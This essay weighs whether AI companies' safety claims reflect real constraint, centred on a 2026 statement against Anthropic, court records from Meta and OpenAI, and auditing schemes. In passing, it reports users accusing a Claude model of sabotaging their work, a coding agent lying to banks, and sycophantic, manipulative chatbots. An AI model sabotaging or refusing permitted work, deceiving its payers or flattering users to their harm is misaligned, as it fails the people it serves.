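On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by Hendrycks, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within about a week, including Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, and Gretchen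 Krueger, who had tested Replika's model at OpenAI.

Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. The breadth of the group is impressive, but it is partly because people can agree that a company's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on whether the words are true.

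The accusations vary in strength:

- *Racing to build self-improving AI.* Anthropic's share-sale filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, told The National, in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), that the company warns in public and boasts to investors "in private". But the filing is a public document that contains warnings too.
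- *Quietly weakening its pledges.* Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause. "Quietly" seems unfair, since it published the new policy and its chief scientist explained the change to TIME.
- *Self-serving lobbying.* The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei wrote in October that it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both could be right if they mean different bills or different stages of the same one.

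The warnings in the filing are poor evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because American companies have to tell investors about serious risks when they sell shares and can be sued if they don't. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price on the first day, but investors may have bought them for the company's revenue growth and ignored the warnings.

The statement doesn't mention manipulation, and Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out that the statement is an accusation about the company's stance, not a technical test of its models. The statement also doesn't quite accuse Anthropic of disbelieving its warnings. Hendrycks described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is closer to self-deception than to lying.

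Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* attacked the signatories, arguing that groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute also want to put AI under central control and so are in no position to accuse Anthropic of seeking power. That may embarrass some of them, but it doesn't apply to accelerationists like Verdon or answer the accusations about Anthropic's conduct.

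The organisers also made the broader claim that such criticism is rare because of funding. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* describes Anthropic's leadership as roughly the only funder of AI safety work and says this discourages people from speaking out. Researchers who hope for grants may well keep quiet, but the heads of several safety organisations signed the statement, so the effect can't be as complete as the newsletter suggests.

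### When the charge cannot fail

Some critics treat a company's warnings as hype and its silence as negligence, which leaves it nothing to say in its own defence. A company can also be criticised both for holding back and for moving too fast. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that users accused Claude Fable 5.2 of sabotaging their work after Anthropic limited some of its AI research skills during training. The same month, the statement's signatories accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can do such research by itself.

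In July 2026, Anthropic declined to sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, citing the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* took the refusal as a sign that the company wanted control of the technology, but others could have called Anthropic reckless if it had signed. The magazine had a stronger case when it reported that Anthropic had secretly throttled AI researchers' use of an earlier model and became open about it only after they noticed, because concealment needs more explanation than caution does.

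Different critics can reasonably want different things. The charge of insincerity becomes irrefutable only when the same critic would count both a warning and its absence as proof of bad faith. To avoid that, a critic has to say what purpose the warning serves and what evidence would count against that claim.

| Alleged purpose | A claim that could be refuted | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
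| Advertising | The company warns of persuasive abilities that its models lack | Outside tests find the abilities |
| Shaping regulation | It supports only rules that hurt competitors more than itself | It backs a rule that costs it more than them |
| Attracting investors | It warns more when it is raising money | It warns just as often at other times |
| Distraction | It says least about harms its products already cause | It discloses such harms before outsiders find them |

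OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened attachment counts somewhat against the distraction claim, because the company published an unflattering figure about its own product. But it did so only after months of bad publicity, so it was not the first to raise the problem.

In May 2025, Sacks made a claim that evidence could refute. He accepted that worries about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate, but said that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The same complaint about Altman's 2023 warning would be partly wrong, because experiments have since confirmed the ability Altman described, though nobody has yet shown that AI has swung an election.

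## Evidence that would separate safety work from reputation management

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Published safety principles are weak evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, because nearly every developer has some. Suppose 95% of the companies that take safety seriously publish principles, and 90% of the others do too. Someone who was 50% confident that a company takes safety seriously should become about 51% confident after finding that it has published principles. Finding that it had published none would be stronger evidence, and should lower their confidence from 50% to about 33%.

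### A launch and a shelved product

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that safety findings can stop a launch at some company, then learns that the company launched a chatbot over its testers' objections, much as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Assume the probability of such a launch is 0.2 if findings can stop a launch, since managers sometimes judge an objection too weak, and 0.6 if they can't. The outsider's estimate then falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

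Suppose the company later shelves a product that its advisers had warned about, as OpenAI did with adult mode. Assume the probability of this is 0.7 if findings can stop a launch and 0.5 if they can't. The 0.5 is high because companies often shelve products for other reasons, such as technical trouble or weak demand. The probability that findings can stop a launch then rises from 25% to (0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5), or about 32%.

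These inputs are pure invention, and the result moves a good deal with them.

| Change to the inputs | After the launch | After the shelved product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32% |
| The testers' objection was vague, so the launch has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 | 40% | 48% |
| The shelved product would have earned a lot, so shelving it has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 | 25% | 70% |
| The outsider starts at 80% instead of 50% | 57% | 65% |

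Whether shelving a product is evidence of safety work depends most on how likely the company would have been to shelve it without safety concerns. An investigator with limited time should therefore look for sales forecasts and engineering problems before more statements about safety.

The calculation also treats the two events as independent, given whether findings can stop a launch. But if the company shelved the product mainly because the earlier launch had embarrassed it, a company that ignores safety findings would probably have shelved it too. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.65 gives a final figure of about 26%.

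### A ranking of the evidence

Evidence is strongest when a company that only wanted to look careful would be very unlikely to produce it. That gives roughly this order, from strongest to weakest:

1. *Safety findings that delayed a profitable launch.* A company with no interest in safety would rarely give up the revenue. The ideal case would have a launch date set in advance, a dated test result and a healthy sales forecast. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, though business customers might have rejected that model anyway.
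2. *Spending on tests that nobody would see.* A test without an audience can't improve a reputation. The company may still be trying to avoid lawsuits, and it may ignore the result, so the spending is better evidence of sincerity than of constraint.
3. *Unfavourable results published before anyone asked.* Anthropic gave its critics material by publishing its experiment with a persuasive coding agent. OpenAI's estimate of users' attachment to ChatGPT came too late to count for as much.
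4. *Rules kept after rivals broke them.* A rival's breach usually makes a rule more expensive to keep and supplies an excuse for dropping it. But a company may also keep the rule to stand out from the rival, as Anthropic does by refusing to carry advertisements.
5. *Lobbying for enforceable rules.* A company that only wanted to look careful should prefer rules it can rewrite. However, an endorsement costs little unless the bill passes, and a company may back a mild bill to head off a harsher one.
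6. *Documents disclosed in court.* Staff usually write these for each other, so they can show who objected and who decided. They rank this low because the opposing lawyers choose which ones to publish. A complete set would belong near the top.
7. *Published principles and numbers of safety papers.* These are cheap, and a count of papers doesn't show whether any of them changed a product.

OpenAI's recent lobbying shows how hard endorsements are to interpret. In September 2026, a top OpenAI executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that the bill would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work.

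The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) would place a real burden on OpenAI, but also on its largest rivals, because the bill's July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard. A company might want rules that bind everyone because it is sincere about safety, or merely because it is tired of dealing with fifty states. OpenAI's support for a strict limit on flattery or emotional attachment would be stronger evidence of sincerity, since it has the most consumers to lose.

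### Restraint that leaves no trace

Outsiders rarely see the kind of decision that safety work ought to produce. For example, if a staff psychologist objects to a planned companion chatbot that texts lonely people at night, the team might drop the plan without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

Suppose safety staff at a company stop four products a year, and outsiders have a 10% chance of hearing about each. The chance that they hear about none is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If safety staff never stopped a product, outsiders would certainly hear about none. Someone who was 50% confident that safety findings can stop products should therefore still be 40% confident after a year without hearing of a case. If outsiders had a 50% chance of hearing about each case, that confidence should fall to 6%.

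No developer is known to have withheld a model for being too persuasive. This is some evidence that none ever did, because a company gains good publicity by announcing its restraint. The evidence is weak, though, because announcing a cancelled product also reveals plans to rivals and could give plaintiffs an admission that the company knew about a danger in the products it did sell. Reckless launches are easier to discover because they can produce victims, lawsuits and angry former employees. Outsiders therefore probably learn of a larger share of a company's reckless launches than of its decisions to withhold a model.

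Safety measures are also often profitable, as when a developer stops a coding agent from lying to the banks that pay for it. Flattery and companionship make better test cases because they can please users while harming them. A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers. If it expects that loss and makes the change anyway, its decision is hard to explain as reputation management.

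Finally, companies choose what to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Developers who let assessors see more usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### What court cases have revealed

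Courts can force companies to disclose records they want to keep private. In October 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over emails and Slack messages and rejected most of its confidentiality claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The messages weren't about persuasion, but a court could also order a developer to disclose its staff's conversations about a flattering model.

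The most detailed public record of staff objecting to a persuasive product comes from Meta. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing the company over harm to children, obtained internal messages about the companion chatbots that it released in early 2024. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several disputes:

- Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were portrayed as minors, and its global safety head agreed. According to a message from February 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also wanted to prevent this.
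- Staff proposed restrictions on sexual conversations. Zuckerberg wanted explicit ones blocked for at least younger teenagers, but notes of a meeting record that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed".
- Staff "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. An employee wrote that the managers in charge of generative AI refused and cited Zuckerberg's decision.

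Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He argued for caution on reputational grounds, asking whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

The documents suggest that safety staff could influence some of the rules but lost when they asked for stronger ones. This fits the launch over objections in the probability example fairly well. However, the state chose the documents, none of them is by Zuckerberg, and Meta accuses the attorney general of "cherry-picking". In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. By then, it had faced a backlash in Congress and was about to go on trial, so it probably acted because of outside pressure rather than the staff's objections.

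Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company produced sworn testimony about the company's safety reviews. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

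Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell said the model posed no great risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said OpenAI's board of directors had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

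Several of the people involved had reasons to criticise OpenAI. Musk owns a competitor. Zilis works for him and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs her own AI company, but she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so her testimony is harder to dismiss. Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman testified he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

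If Murati is right, a manager could try to get around OpenAI's safety review with a false statement, which makes the review a weak constraint. But someone who wants to skip a review must expect it to at least delay them, so her testimony is also slight evidence that the review had some effect on launches.

Lawsuits can also make one piece of evidence look like several. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project, alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of testing for GPT-4o to a week. No court had tested the claim when the plaintiff filed it. The complaint quotes the remark about GPT-4o's launch party that an OpenAI whistleblower had already made to the Washington Post. Someone who treated the newspaper report and the complaint as separate evidence would be counting the same employee's remark twice.

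Court cases may reveal more about persuasion. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. If the cases reach discovery, the states could ask who set ChatGPT's usage targets and what the safety staff said about them.

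Court records usually become available years after a launch, and only when someone has suffered a harm specific enough to support a lawsuit. A voter influenced by a chatbot's false claim will probably never sue. Companies may also respond to embarrassing disclosures by telling staff to write less down.

### Four tests for persuasive systems

Better evidence would come from records that a company creates before it knows whether they will make it look good.

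#### Thresholds registered before testing

Before testing a model, a company could file a short plan with an outside body. The plan would state whom the company will test, which older model it will use for comparison, what result counts as too persuasive, and what the company will do if the model reaches that result. For example, the company might promise not to rent the model to political campaigns if the model moves opinions five points more than GPT-5 did.

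Registration stops a company from repeating a test until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a model is over the limit but has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. A company that runs five tests and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of reporting a pass.

A plan also has to allow for measurement error. Chen and colleagues registered their analysis plans before comparing models from four developers. In an experiment with 12,988 people, their standard errors were 1.1 to 1.4 points for each model on each issue. A study of that size could detect a five-point jump in persuasiveness but could not reliably detect a one-point jump. The plan should therefore specify what happens when the result is unclear. Otherwise the company will face pressure to decide that the model is just below the threshold, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

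An auditor or regulator could hold the plans and publish each one when the model comes out. A company could still set a threshold that no model would ever reach, but outsiders could see that it had done so.

#### Outside measurement of each release

University researchers can already measure how persuasive released models are without a developer's permission, using the same issues and instructions for all of them, but their results lag behind new releases. Chen and colleagues had to run a second experiment in November 2025 because newer models had come out since the first. It did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later that month, and their paper is dated March 2026. A permanent panel of volunteers, funded by a foundation or a government, could shorten the delay. Testing before release would also require the developer's cooperation or a law compelling it.

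The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from "robustness assessments", in which outsiders use different methods. Robustness assessments are more important for persuasion, because a developer can run a competent test of political arguments and learn nothing about whether its companion chatbot makes lonely people dependent.

Musk has proposed that AI companies test each other's models. Competitors have the skills and a motive to find faults, but they might exaggerate them or agree to test each other leniently.

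#### Logs of launch objections and outcomes

A company could log every safety objection to a planned product, including who made it, who decided, what changed and how much revenue the company expected. The log would include products the company abandoned, so it would show some of the restraint that otherwise goes unseen.

Suppose a year's log contains 40 objections, of which 10 delayed or changed a launch. If all 10 concerned products that the company expected to earn little, and every objection to a lucrative product failed, safety findings would seem to affect launches only when little revenue is at stake. Researchers could also check what happened after the company overruled an objection. If most of the feared harms never appeared, those decisions may have been reasonable.

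A committee of the board could keep the log, but someone outside the company should be able to read it. A court-appointed monitor like the one New Mexico has requested in its case against Meta would be suitable. According to Fortune (2026), the state wants Meta to pay for the monitor, who could investigate the company's internal systems, take confidential reports from staff and publish regular findings for at least five years. Meta says the state's demands would infringe parents' rights and free expression.

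Staff might put fewer objections in writing if they expected plaintiffs to read them. A monitor could reduce this problem by publishing totals and keeping the individual entries confidential.

#### Comparisons before and after a rival's release or a new law

Researchers can compare what a company does before and after its incentives change. For example, OpenAI announced its text watermark only after an EU law required one.

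Researchers could prepare a better comparison for June 2027, when New York will restrict emotionally manipulative and sycophantic responses to minors. They could run the same scripted conversations through teenage and adult test accounts, in New York and elsewhere, starting several months earlier because companies may adapt before the deadline. If flattery fell in June only for New York's teenagers, the law would be the likely cause. If it fell for everyone, the cause would be less clear, because the company might have applied a change made for New York to all its users. Companies might also block the test accounts, and New Mexico has already asked a court to reinstate undercover accounts on Meta's platform.

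An auditor with access to the log could compare the weeks before and after a rival's release. If the company tested for less time or overruled more objections afterward, its safety rules probably weaken under competition.

### Auditing schemes in 2026

Several new schemes could supply outsiders with the access that such tests need, but most of them were designed for other risks.

| Scheme | Must developers have an audit? | Starts | Coverage of persuasion |
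|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, every year for large developers | January 2028 | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | January 2029, though the governor has brought some deadlines forward | Possible where another state law calls for an audit |
| White House accord | No | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not among the risks it names |
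| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | No | No date | Includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers. Its law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will check whether each company has followed its own framework for catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or property damage from weapons, autonomous attacks or a model that escapes control. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had never tested for manipulation. The public will see only a "high-level summary" of each audit, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a company might be able to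 leave out awkward details.

California's laws bar auditors from assessing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must also keep their reports for ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. That gives developers a reason to pay for one voluntarily, but also to prefer an undemanding auditor.

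On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It commits each of them to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees both sets of findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that the accord has no penalties and names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unprompted. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines will show fairly soon whether the companies keep a promise that no law enforces, though hiring an auditor is much easier than following the auditor's recommendations.

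Brundage and colleagues' proposal comes closest to what the tests for persuasion would require. They want auditors to read governance records, interview staff and choose their own measurements. They define four levels of assurance. They think current practice reaches the first level at best, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit in the next few years would depend partly on the company's honesty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote such audits, according to Fortune (2026).

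Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, and California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of the state's auditor laws, has warned that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A common fund that charged every developer and assigned the auditors would make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess, since no company could replace an auditor it disliked.

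Auditors also depend on staff who feel free to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, quotes OpenAI as saying that the employees broke its rules on sensitive information and that it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in either case, employees who saw the dismissals may decide not to tell an auditor about an objection that managers overruled.

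An auditor who does hear of one may be unable to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves, and that companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find. For a persuasive chatbot, that duty could be as simple as keeping the product away from teenagers or campaigns until it passes the test the company registered.
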